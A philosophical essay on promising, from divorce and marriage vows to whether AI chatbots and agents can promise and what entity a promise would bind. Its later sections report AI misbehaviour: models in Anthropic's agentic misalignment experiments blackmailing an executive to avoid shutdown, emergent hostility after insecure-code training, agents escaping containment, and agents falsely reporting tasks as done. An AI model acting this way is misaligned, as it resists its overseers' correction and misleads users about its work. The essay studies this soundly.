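The "hard-line" response is to give up the third claim and accept that such a divorce is normally wrong. Philosophy Now's *The Morality of Getting Divorced* emphasizes the strength of the promise by noting how seriously people make it, how carefully many couples choose its words, and how much damage breaking it can do. Another response is that the hardship of a failed marriage outweighs the promise. Brake objects that this would excuse people from far too many promises.

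Brake's solution is to deny that vows to love someone are promises. People can't control whether they go on loving each other, so someone who tries to promise it hasn't promised anything. Austin would have called this a misfire. Landers (2021) argues instead that divorce does break a promise but can still be permissible.

Brake's solution works best for vows that are only about feelings. In an interview with the University of Rochester (2025), Cheryl Mendelson defends the traditional vows and says that she and her husband promised to "love, honor, keep, and be faithful", whatever happened, until death. A person can decide to be faithful, as Marušić argued about the groom. Even a promise to love someone may partly concern how the couple treat each other. So Brake's objection doesn't seem to rule out at least some of what couples promise.

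Liberman offers a different solution, in which spouses pledge to act in certain ways unconditionally for as long as they remain married. The vow forbids a husband to neglect his wife because she has fallen ill, but he doesn't break it by divorcing her. He can therefore get out of the vow by leaving, which may seem to bring back Hobbes's problem, but the vow binds him until he leaves. If he has an affair while they are married, he can't excuse it by saying he could have filed for divorce, just as an employee who steals from the till can't excuse the theft by saying he could have resigned.

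But many couples also promise to stay married. A bride who hears "until death parts us" would not expect the groom to mean "until one of us leaves". For couples who make this vow, Landers's view seems more accurate than Liberman's. A spouse who leaves may have good reason to, but has still broken a promise and owes the other at least an explanation.

### Without a second person

Suppose instead that a couple divorce by agreement. Neither can accuse the other of breaking a promise, because each has released the other. Yet they may still feel they have failed to do something they solemnly undertook. Religious couples can explain this if they think they also made a vow to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomas Aquinas regarded vows as promises to God, so a spouse's release would not be enough to cancel them. Other couples are left with something more like Ruth's commitment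 not to drink. They set themselves a standard and didn't meet it, but they no longer owe it to anyone else to meet it.

If Ruth wants more than this, she can ring Sam and say, "I promise you I won't drink this year." He could then ask her in March whether she has kept it, and she would owe him an honest answer. If she changed her mind in the autumn, even after careful thought, she would have to ask him to release her, and he might let her off too easily or refuse when she had good reason to ask. If she promises only herself, she can still break her word by drinking at the party, but if she decides after careful thought that she was wrong to give up wine, nobody else has a claim that could stop her.

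## Could an AI system perform the act of promising?

Sam is worried that a strike will stop his flight, so on Monday he asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies that no union has called a strike yet and adds, "I will check this again on Friday." It runs on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, so it might have produced that sentence just because helpful people often write such things.

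Even from Ruth, the sentence might not be a promise, since "I will" can also state an intention. Suppose instead that Sam types "Do you promise?" and the reply is "Yes, I promise." This reply uses the explicit wording of a promise, but whether anyone has promised depends on what else a promise requires of its speaker, and the main theories differ on this.

| Theory | What the speaker needs | How the chatbot compares |
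|---|---|---|
| Practice (Hume, Rawls) | To use the words under the rules of promising and be someone the rules apply to. Rawls adds that the speaker freely takes the benefits of the practice or uses its opportunities. | It produces the right words. People could extend the rules to chatbots, but it isn't clear that a chatbot benefits from anything. |
| Expectation (Scanlon) | To lead Sam deliberately to expect the check, knowing that he wants to be sure of it. | Sam may well expect the check. The doubt is whether the chatbot meant him to. |
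| Normative power (Raz, Owens) | To communicate an intention to take on a duty and so give Sam the right to decide. | It would need some grasp of duties, and conduct of its own to give him authority over. |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | To express readiness to commit itself together with Sam, with both knowing this. | It would need to be able to know what Sam is ready for. |
| Expressed resolution (Liberman) | To express a resolution to check, even an insincere one. | The sentence looks like such an expression, but it may not be one if the chatbot can't form resolutions at all. |

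The practice theory seems the easiest for an AI system to satisfy, because people made the rules of promising and could change them. But Rawls thinks these rules have no moral force by themselves, so a chatbot that owes nobody fairness would be subject to them without having a duty to follow them. The other theories require the speaker to have certain mental capacities, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have them.

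### Meaning something by the words

In *Chatting with Bots*, a paper about whether chatbots can assert things, Williams and Bayne (2024) imagine ants that happen to trace a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. The ants haven't asserted anything, because they didn't intend to say anything. In H. P. Grice's influential account of meaning, which Searle adapted for promises, a speaker who means something intends her hearer to believe it partly because he recognises that she intends him to.

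Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't have intentions like this, because they don't understand minds. He leaves open whether they have simpler intentions. His argument goes like this:

1. Nothing can learn about causes purely from non-causal statistics unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
2. Developers train language models on such statistics without building in any causal assumptions.
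3. So language models don't understand causes.
4. Understanding beliefs, desires and intentions means having a theory of what causes them and what they cause.
5. So language models don't understand mental states.
6. Speech acts require intentions about the hearer's mental states.
7. So language models can't perform speech acts, including promises.

Step 1 comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers worked. They think that in this region droughts tend to bring on rain, and that droughts also make people pray. In Pearl's notation, their view is that

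P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain),

where "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen instead of just observing it. The correlation between prayer and rain cannot by itself decide between this explanation and the hypothesis that prayer causes rain.

Step 2 is questionable, because the text that developers use includes explanations like the economists' and reports of many experiments, so it is not much like a table of prayers and rainfall. Tiehen could reply that a reader with no idea of causation wouldn't understand the word "cause" in these reports. He makes a similar point about trying to teach a machine what pain is by describing its causes and effects. But that is a claim about what understanding requires, which Pearl's point about statistics doesn't establish.

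Developers also do more than train models to continue text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model does nothing but predict words from the fact that its training began with predicting words. Later training rewards certain answers over others. Developers can also train AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, by letting them change a computer program and see whether it then works. Such an agent gets the results of its own interventions, so Pearl's point about passive observation applies to it less directly.

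Research on what happens inside these networks also shows that it is risky to use a general description of a network's training to infer what it can't learn. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a network of the same general type to trace variables through simple programs. It relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but eventually learned a general method that worked for any variables and values. Results for ordinary language models are more mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models could form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that their other knowledge could override it when logic and belief conflicted. Neither experiment shows that a model understands causes.

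Step 5 seems to conflict with how well language models do on tests about other people's minds. Some of these tests use nested questions, such as what one person knows that another believes. In one study that Tiehen cites, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 got 93% of the most deeply nested questions right, compared with 82% for people. He suggests that models do this by learning which words go together. People have to infer someone's pain from her crying, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying". This could be right, since Millière and Buckner report that language models still fail some reasoning problems after changes that people find trivial.

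Tiehen also argues that a model that understood minds would constantly use this understanding to lie, plead and make threats to achieve its goals. He says that if models regularly did this, it would be compelling evidence against him. He discounts the threat that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made against the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023, because the chatbot did nothing to follow it up. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic, provides stronger evidence. It describes experiments in which models from several developers handled email at a fictional company. When the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, many of the models tried to blackmail him.

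The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so this is not the regular behaviour that Tiehen asks for. But it isn't clear that he should count any behaviour as evidence. If associations between words can explain correct answers about what people believe, they can presumably explain a well-aimed threat too. A lack of threats doesn't show a lack of understanding either, since a good nurse understands what frightens her patients and doesn't use it against them.

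Tiehen acknowledges that step 6 is an assumption. On some other theories, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and she may not need to think about anyone's mental states to express it. Williams and Bayne add that Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for ordinary adults, who often talk without working out what the other person thinks.

Tiehen's argument therefore doesn't rule out promises by language models, but some of step 6 is hard to avoid for promises in particular. When Ruth promises Sam a lift, she gives him the power to insist on it or let her off. She doesn't need Grice's nested intentions, but if she had no idea that Sam could want things or make decisions, she wouldn't understand what she was giving him.

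### Something less than a promise

Perhaps a chatbot can partly promise. Williams and Bayne defend a similar view about assertion. They note that developers train chatbots to give accurate information, and that chatbots can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. If someone challenges an answer, a chatbot can give reasons for it or retract it. But chatbots may lack full understanding, beliefs and intentions, the ability to think about other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion.

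Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers. If someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only partly. They call her a proto-asserter, and think current chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. Chatbots can partly understand many words, for example, much as a blind person can partly understand "red".

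Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree. They call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne reply that it would be strange if children acquired the whole ability to assert in an instant. This is a good reply about assertion, but it works less well for promising. Sam's claim on Ruth may be weak or strong, but either she has a duty he can release her from or she has none. The abilities needed for promising can develop gradually even if each promise either binds or doesn't.

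Parents often treat a young child's promise as binding before it fully is. If a four-year-old promises to tidy her room and forgets, her father may remind her that she promised, to teach her how to promise, but he would be silly to feel betrayed. We could call her words a proto-promise, as long as we don't infer that she owes her father half of what an adult would.

Training a system to make promises would also differ from training it to make assertions. Williams and Bayne cite Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's view that training for accuracy can give a model's sentences the function of describing the world. But a promise isn't meant to describe what will happen anyway. For "I will check this again on Friday" to function as a promise, developers would have to train the system to do on Friday what it said on Monday it would do. A system can be very accurate about airline strikes without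 such training.

### An intention that lasts until Friday

A basic chatbot does nothing between messages, so if Sam doesn't write again, it won't check anything on Friday. An AI agent with a scheduling tool could create a calendar entry that starts a new search on Friday morning.

The entry by itself resembles Ruth's alarm clock more than her intention to get up. An intention, as Bratman describes it, also shapes the rest of a person's plans. Researchers have found internal states in language models that do a small part of this. Williams and Bayne describe a 2023 study by Todd and colleagues, who located a state corresponding to a task such as translating English into Spanish and could start or stop the translation by changing that state. The state guides what the model does, as an intention would, but it concerns the current task, not what the model will do in four days.

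Millière and Buckner discuss a less demanding idea of agency, proposed by Butlin in 2025, in which a system is an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many AI agents arguably qualify, although most pursue goals their designers gave them rather than a coherent set of their own. Critics also point out that a language model's answers can change when someone rewords a question, which makes it doubtful that the model has stable beliefs. The same instability would make it doubtful that the model has stable intentions.

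But the plan doesn't have to be stored in the model. Suppose an agent reads its calendar entry on Friday, finds that the airline's website is down and looks for news of the strike elsewhere. If the airline had cancelled the flight on Wednesday, the agent would have deleted the entry. The whole system would then do much of what Bratman says a planner does, even though the model itself retained nothing between Monday and Friday. This kind of planning may be the easiest to engineer of the capacities that promising seems to require.

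Planning isn't enough, though, because an agent can plan to check on Friday without owing anyone a check, just as Ruth can plan her own breakfast. Ruth can also be bound by a promise she never intended to keep, so a speaker needs the ability to form lasting intentions but doesn't have to intend to do what she promises.

### Acting because one owes it

Ruth can also get up on Friday because she owes it to Sam. Butlin and Viebahn argue that even assertion requires a related ability, because a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction her for breaking the norms of assertion. Others must keep track of her credibility, she must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for her. Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but nobody can sanction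 it because it has nothing to lose. They think the same is true of current chatbots, since something probably has to be conscious, or care about something, to have interests that a loss of credibility could damage.

Having something to lose matters most if people keep promises to protect their reputations, as Hume thought they do at first. It matters less for the woman on the desert island, who can see that she owes it to the dying man to keep her promise even though she would lose nothing by breaking it.

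On Raz's view, a system that treated its promise to Sam as a duty would disregard certain reasons for breaking it. If another user asked for something slightly more useful on Friday, it would still check for strikes. Before dropping the task, it would ask Sam to release it from the promise. Developers could probably produce this behaviour, and it would make the system more useful to Sam. But a system might behave this way only because it has an instruction to finish every scheduled task. It would then treat Sam's request like a reminder to back up its files, a task it doesn't owe to anyone.

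Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) make a similar argument about apologies in *Chatbot apologies*. In one example, a user tells Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that its bad advice cost him $130. It replies that it is really sorry, that his trust is important to it, and that it wants to "help make things right". They think such apologies are empty. A full apology includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong, which is much like a promise. They argue that chatbots lack the first-person attitudes this requires, and that they are not moral agents who could decide to change. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not the chatbot made a mistake.

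Magnus and colleagues say that many chatbots lose all context when the user closes the window. This evidence has already become less important because, as they acknowledge, better versions can use earlier conversations. They reply that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, it hasn't necessarily had a change of heart.

Only part of this carries over to promises. An insincere apology isn't worth much, because the recipient usually wants to know that the other person is sorry. But an insincere promise still binds, so a chatbot's lack of feeling wouldn't by itself prevent it from promising. The objection about moral agency does carry over. Sam can hold Ruth to an insincere promise because she can recognise what she owes him, even if she would rather not.

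Some philosophers suggest that people only make believe that chatbots assert things. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that this pretence can be useful. Someone can tell a friend to look above Orion's belt without believing there is a hunter in the sky, and the story still helps them both find the right stars. Similarly, a user can learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as testimony. Pretending that a chatbot has apologised is less useful, because it teaches the user only about an imaginary apologiser.

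A pretend promise falls somewhere in between. If the system reliably runs the searches it schedules, Sam can treat its sentence as a promise and learn that he will probably hear about the strike on Friday. But he could learn this from a forecast too. If no message arrives, the pretence doesn't give him anyone to complain to. He may have a complaint against the company that runs the chatbot, but in that case the company made him a promise.

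### Two uses of the idea in engineering

Engineers who design systems of interacting programs have needed something like promises for decades, and they have mostly avoided questions about minds. Munindar Singh and other computer scientists developed the idea of a social commitment, which has four parts. In Sam's case, these would be:

- **Debtor:** the chatbot, which has to act.
- **Creditor:** Sam, for whom it has to act.
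- **Condition:** Friday arrives.
- **Action:** the chatbot checks for strikes.

Researchers write a commitment between programs as C(debtor, creditor, condition, action). Once the condition is true, the debtor must act. The commitment ends when the debtor acts or the creditor releases the debtor. The rules can also allow a debtor to cancel, perhaps with a penalty, or allow another program to take over as debtor or creditor. Programs create and change commitments by sending messages that others can observe. This is useful when the programs belong to different companies, because no program can inspect the others' internal workings to find out what they are set up to do.

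Social commitments capture a lot of what philosophers say about promises. The action is for a particular party, who can release the debtor. Commitments can also be transferred, as in debt collection, which is hard to explain on several philosophical theories. But social commitments don't include a reason for the debtor to care. A rule makes a certain message count as creating a commitment, much as Searle's rule makes certain words count as a promise. If the debtor doesn't act, the system records a violation, but this doesn't show that anyone has wronged the creditor.

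Promise Theory leaves out even more. Mark Burgess devised it to model CFEngine, a program for managing computers. In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) define a promise as an apparent intention that the promisor has made known to at least one other party. They apply this definition even to objects, counting the coloured bands on a resistor as a promise that its resistance is within 5% of 500 ohms. They suggest that in such cases we can imagine an intelligent agent making the promise on the object's behalf.

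Bergstra and Burgess don't deny that promises can create obligations, but they think obligations are rather useless in a world of artificial agents. In their view, a promise matters to the extent that it reduces uncertainty. Each agent that knows about a promise judges for itself whether the promisor kept it, and adjusts its trust in the promisor accordingly. A promise from someone whom nobody trusts is therefore worth nothing. This is a sensible way to choose between suppliers of resistors, but it gives the wrong result about Ruth. After she has left Sam on the doorstep three times, her next promise barely reduces his uncertainty, but it still binds her.

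The theory also gives the promisee very little control. If someone writes in her diary that she will throw her friend a surprise party, and then tells a third person, she has made a promise even though her friend knows nothing about it. In *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2014), a promise ends when the promisor keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or when it becomes outdated. Ruth could withdraw hers on Thursday night without asking Sam, and she would lose only some of his trust. Bergstra and Burgess use "promise" for something closer to what philosophers call a stated intention.

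Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applies Promise Theory to AI agents, after reports that some had escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. His basic principle is that nothing can promise on behalf of anything else. He treats the language model, the software that runs it and the tools it uses as separate agents, each of which can promise only its own behaviour. This helps explain what may be wrong with the sentence Sam received. The model produced it, but other software has to start the search on Friday and a search tool has to return the news. Unless those parts are set up to do this, the sentence is about things the model doesn't control.

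Burgess also holds that whoever receives a service is responsible for making sure they get it, if necessary by accepting several offers at once. On this principle, Sam should have booked a taxi in case Ruth didn't come. This is good advice for designing a computer network, where any part may fail. But people make promises partly so that others don't need a backup, and if Ruth stays in bed, she can't defend herself by saying that Sam should have booked a taxi.

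### A program that cannot do otherwise

Suppose engineers build a service that is certain to work. Once Sam signs up on Monday, nobody can stop the program or change its code, which he has checked himself. On Friday at five it will search for news of strikes and send him the result. Sam can be surer of the service than of Ruth, who might oversleep or change her mind. According to Promise Theory, the service has made a promise and will keep it.

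On most philosophical accounts, the service hasn't made a promise. Sam can plan around what it will do without trusting anyone to keep their word, just as he can when Ruth has a shift at the airport. He also can't release the service as he could release Ruth from a promise. If he cancels his trip on Wednesday, it will still send him a message on Friday. The engineers could add a button that lets him stop it, but this would give him the kind of control he has over his alarm clock, whereas Ruth's promise gives him a say over whether she must drive.

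Someone who can't fail to do something can still promise to do it, so the service's inability to fail doesn't explain why it can't promise. Suppose Ruth were so conscientious that she could never bring herself to leave a friend on his doorstep. She could still promise Sam a lift, and he would be lucky to have her promise. She can't let him down because she sees what she owes him, whereas the service would run in exactly the same way if it owed him nothing, or if he had never wanted to know about the strike.

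If the engineers told Sam on Monday that he could count on a message, they may have promised him one, and they could have chosen to build something less reliable. If a fault they should have found stops the message from arriving, he can demand an explanation from them. He can also forgive them, but not the program, though he might reasonably stop using it.

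## If an AI system promised, what would be bound?

Suppose an AI system could make promises. Sam has written a memoir, and on Monday an AI assistant tells him, "I promise to review your manuscript on Friday." The assistant saves a note of the promise, and Sam ends the conversation. On Thursday, the company that runs the assistant replaces its language model with a newer one. On Friday, a scheduling program starts the new model, which reads the note.

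When Ruth says "I promise", she is clearly the one who will owe the drive. The assistant's "I" could refer to several things, some of which won't last until Friday.

| Candidate | What it is | Is it still there on Friday? | Could it review the manuscript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training produced, stored in a file | Only if the company kept the old file | Only if someone runs the old file and supplies the note |
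| The instance | The old model as it ran in Monday's conversation | No | No |
| The character | The helpful assistant that the model presents to Sam | Perhaps, if the new model presents the same one | Yes, by means of the new model |
| The deployed system | The model with its memory, schedule and tools | Yes, with one part replaced | Yes |
| The company | The firm that runs the system | Yes | Yes, with the system or a human reader |

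Philosophers who discuss these candidates have mostly asked which of them, if any, has a mind, but a promisor also has to exist when the promise falls due.

### The weights and the instance

A language model consists of layers of simple units, and Millière and Buckner explain that each connection between units has a numerical weight. Developers adjust the weights in training, but talking to Sam doesn't alter them. If the weights were the promisor, they would have acquired a duty on Monday without changing.

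In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that people don't talk to abstract models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons: a model is a mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation though its instances do, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. If the company has archived Monday's weights, they still exist on Friday, much as a piece of music exists when nobody is playing it.

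An instance is one running copy of a model, but it is hard to say where one copy ends. Different machines may handle successive replies in one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware runs it.

They defend this choice by looking at how models work. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce later tokens. Some of these results resemble intentions. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line, and then guided the words that led up to that word.

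So an instance may have something like an intention, which makes it a better candidate than the weights for having meant what it said to Sam. But this intention-like state, like the translation state that Todd and colleagues found, concerns only the current task, and Monday's instance stops running when Sam closes the window.

### Following the conversation

Chalmers himself holds that people talk to a thread, which lasts as long as the conversation. He defines a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the whole conversation so far from the one before (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares this to an online shopping cart. Machines around the world track its contents, but the customer can still put a book in it today and find it there tomorrow.

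A thread can survive a change of model. If the company reopened Monday's conversation on Friday and gave the new model the full transcript, Chalmers would say that Sam was dealing with the same thing as before. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the old one's intermediate results and has to process the transcript from the start to produce its own. If the switch came halfway through Claude's line of verse, the new model might work toward ending it with "habit" without ever representing "rabbit". They conclude that a conversation that changes models probably contains two minds, one after the other. If the company kept the same model and only moved the conversation to another machine, the rebuilt results would be almost identical, so they allow that the same instance might continue.

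In Sam's case, the model receives only a note on Friday, so on a literal reading of Chalmers's definition, the thread ended on Monday. But it would be odd if Sam's claim to a review depended on whether the company had saved the transcript or a summary, since a one-line note can record a promise more clearly than forty pages of conversation. The thing that owes Sam a review on Friday may therefore not be the thing he was talking to on Monday.

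On other accounts, the speaker is even more short-lived. Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, argues that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, because each step is processed separately and connected to the next only by the transcript and similar weights. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, each token has its own, so the thread that produced "I" would end before another produced "promise".

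### The character

Sam would probably say that the assistant promised, meaning the patient, bookish character he was chatting with. Developers train models to present a character like this, and Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Beckmann and Butlin think that a stable character, or persona, may help to mark out a mind. They consider two versions, one tied to a single conversation and one tied to a model. In Sam's case, the first persona would be gone by Monday evening and the second by Thursday.

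An update can also change the character itself. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to half of the test questions, including ones that had nothing to do with code. Models trained on secure code gave none. If Thursday's update went wrong in this way, the assistant would still have the same name and note but might no longer try to help Sam.

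Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe a version of the character that doesn't depend on one model. They argue that it arises between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other. In their view, the character is real if people need to attribute beliefs and desires to it to predict the conversation well, so it could continue even if several models took turns producing its words. But their account is about conversations, and on Friday the new model may write the whole review while Sam is at work, without talking to him.

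They contrast such characters with those in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Callum plays a bard and his friend Roberta plays a queen. The bard has no mind of his own, because Callum's and Roberta's minds explain everything that happens. If the bard promises the queen a song, Callum doesn't owe Roberta a song after the game. If conversations with chatbots are make-believe too, as Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, the assistant's promise may be no more binding than the bard's.

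Even if the character is real, Friday's assistant may resemble Monday's without being the same one. Ruth's twin sister could share Ruth's manner and values and still not owe Sam a drive. And as Ricoeur pointed out, Ruth has to keep her word even if her character changes. So a similar character is neither sufficient nor necessary for being the promisor.

### The system and the company

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes a bare language model from the larger system that contains it. One example is a simple question-answering program. Before the model receives a user's question, the program adds hidden text that introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent. The model continues the text, and the user sees the continuation as an answer. Sam's assistant has more parts than this, including a memory for notes, a scheduler and a tool for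 opening files.

This system produced the promise on Monday. An update on Thursday replaced one of its parts, but on Friday it has the note, the manuscript and the means to write a review. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that an agent's deployment determines what it can do, and this system could not keep its promise without the scheduler.

It is less clear what counts as the same system. The company might change the model this week, the memory software next month and the scheduler after that, until nothing remains from Monday except Sam's account and the note. Perhaps no single answer is right for every purpose. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jones and colleagues think people can count language models at different levels in different contexts, and Shanahan has since suggested that a model's "I" may vary in the same way. For a promise, it makes sense to look for something Sam can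 still hold to the promise on Friday, and the deployed system meets this condition better than an instance does.

If a company's AI assistant promises to read Sam's manuscript, the company is best placed to keep that promise, since it could pay a human editor to read the manuscript if the system broke down. But the company made the promise only if the assistant was entitled to speak for it. A hotel porter who promises a guest a free month's stay hasn't committed the hotel. If the assistant had no such authority, what the company owes Sam is partly a legal question.

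### A thousand copies

On Monday, a thousand instances of the model may be running on the same weights, and only one of them is talking to Sam. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise this problem with a story about a man whose AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up his internet connection. Months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether he has one agent, which did this, or eighteen agents, one of which did.

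If the weights made the promise to Sam, there is one promisor, and any of the thousand instances could keep the promise by reviewing the manuscript. If none does, the promisor has broken its word, and an instance that spent Friday explaining a stranger's tax return is part of that promisor, although it had no way of learning that Sam existed. People can also break promises they have forgotten, but they made those promises themselves, and someone can remind them.

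Chalmers compares language models to the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have separate work and home personalities, neither of which remembers the other's life. Suppose a woman's work personality promises to cover a colleague's shift. Her home personality shares her body, much as the thousand instances share their weights, but it would be strange to blame her home personality for breaking a promise it never heard of. Chalmers leans towards the view that identity depends on memory and other psychological links. On that view, one instance's promise doesn't bind the others.

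Copies made after the promise are different. If the company duplicates Monday's conversation and continues it in two places, both versions contain the promise, and neither has a better claim to have made it. We could treat them like two people who borrow £100 together. The lender can ask either for the full £100 but gets it back only once. Sam could likewise expect a review from either copy, and once one had written it, the other would no longer have to.

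Looking at who can be released from a promise also helps to show what is bound. Suppose Sam finds a human editor on Wednesday and tells the assistant in a new conversation not to bother. If Monday's instance was the promisor, he has told the wrong instance, and the one that promised no longer exists. If the system was the promisor and its conversations share a memory, Sam has released the system from its promise, and the new instance can delete the note.

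Asking the assistant which copy it is won't settle the matter, because its answer depends on its training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with no mention of preferences or goals. They then asked each model whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was itself. Before this training, the models said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, those trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70%, and those trained to identify with a single running process never did.

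The training also affected how models responded when a maintainer proposed to shut them down and give their work to an identical deployment. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of answers, compared with 11% for those trained to identify with one process. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and none concerned a promise. But they suggest that developers could influence whether Friday's assistant treats Monday's promise as its own. Hao and Ho note that neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says exactly what the model's "I" refers to.

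### Promises that outlast the staff

Institutions regularly keep promises after the people who made them have left. Suppose an editor tells Sam that her publishing house will give him a decision by June, and she leaves in April. The house still owes him a decision because she had the authority to speak for it, and her successor takes over her unfinished work. If she also promised to come to his birthday party, that promise still binds only her.

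On this comparison, Thursday's update is like a change of staff at a company. But AI agents often lack the arrangements that make such changes harmless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company has to register a subsidiary, while an AI agent can create copies and helpers without any record of what legal authority each one has.

Arbel and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, but only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. Sam could check on Monday that the assistant's promise carried the certificate, and on Friday he would have a claim against the same corporation, no matter how many times its models had been replaced. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to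 respect such claims because a corporation that lost a lawsuit would lose money and computing power that the managers need for their own goals. Hume gave his farmers a similar selfish reason for keeping their word.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) goes further, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can confer for practical reasons, such as giving people someone to make a contract with. Either proposal would give Sam somewhere to take his complaint. But a publishing house also has employees who can see that they ought to answer him, and conferring a legal status on an AI system can't give it that ability.

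### What a note can do

Birch compares a chatbot's successive steps to doctors who hand over a patient with clinical notes. Reading the notes tells the second doctor what the first one wrote, but it doesn't make her the first doctor. Keeling and Street answer that two instances of one model are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions. Their reply may work for Wednesday, but the model is different on Friday, so Birch's comparison fits Sam's case well.

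It also shows how far notes can help one person keep another's promise. If the first doctor said, "We'll ring you on Friday with your results," the second can read this and ring, which keeps the surgery's promise. But if the first doctor promised to be at the patient's bedside herself, the second can't keep that promise for her. The promise to Sam could be of either kind. If he wants a competent review, the new model can provide one. But if he asked this assistant because he liked its remarks about his first chapter, a new model with different tastes gives him less than he was promised.

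Ruth doesn't need to remember a promise for it to bind her. Suppose she hits her head on Wednesday, forgets the whole week, and then finds "Sam, airport, Friday at six, PROMISED" in her diary. She still has to drive him. If her sister reads the entry, she learns that Ruth owes Sam a drive, but she doesn't owe him one herself, because Ruth is the one who promised. The promise creates the duty, and the diary only records it. If a prankster wrote the entry, Ruth would owe Sam nothing, and if someone tore out a genuine one, she would still owe him the drive.

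The note can therefore replace Ruth's memory, but it can't by itself make Friday's model the promisor. The model is in Ruth's position if it belongs to something that made the promise and still exists; otherwise it is in her sister's. The most plausible candidate is the deployed system, provided the company has set it up so that later instances inherit the commitments of earlier ones.

The note can't replace Ruth's character either. She reads her diary and gets her keys because she cares about keeping her word, whereas a new model might read Sam's note and treat it as out of date. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent has in its memory, the goals and plans that constrain its behaviour, and how it describes itself. An assistant could have the note in its memory, say that it always keeps its promises, and still not open Sam's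 manuscript.

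## Do today's AI agents do what they say they will do?

On Friday evening, Sam looks for the review of his manuscript, but it isn't there. The company may not have given the assistant a scheduler to start it on Friday. The assistant may have started and had the note in its memory, but not acted on it. Someone else who uses the account may have told it not to do the review. Or it may have had something to gain by doing another task instead. Researchers have tested language models for each of these failures separately. The failures have different causes, and preventing one can make another more common.

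### Promising the impossible

*Empty Commitments* calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. A chatbot that runs only when Sam writes to it can't remind him at nine tomorrow, so its promise "I'll remind you at nine" is empty from the start. The researchers also counted two related failures. A model might write "Done! Reminder set" without setting one, or it might have a reminder tool, promise a reminder and not use the tool.

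The study tested four small models, with 8 to 14 billion weights each, on 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow morning or remembering a shellfish allergy for next time. Each model worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

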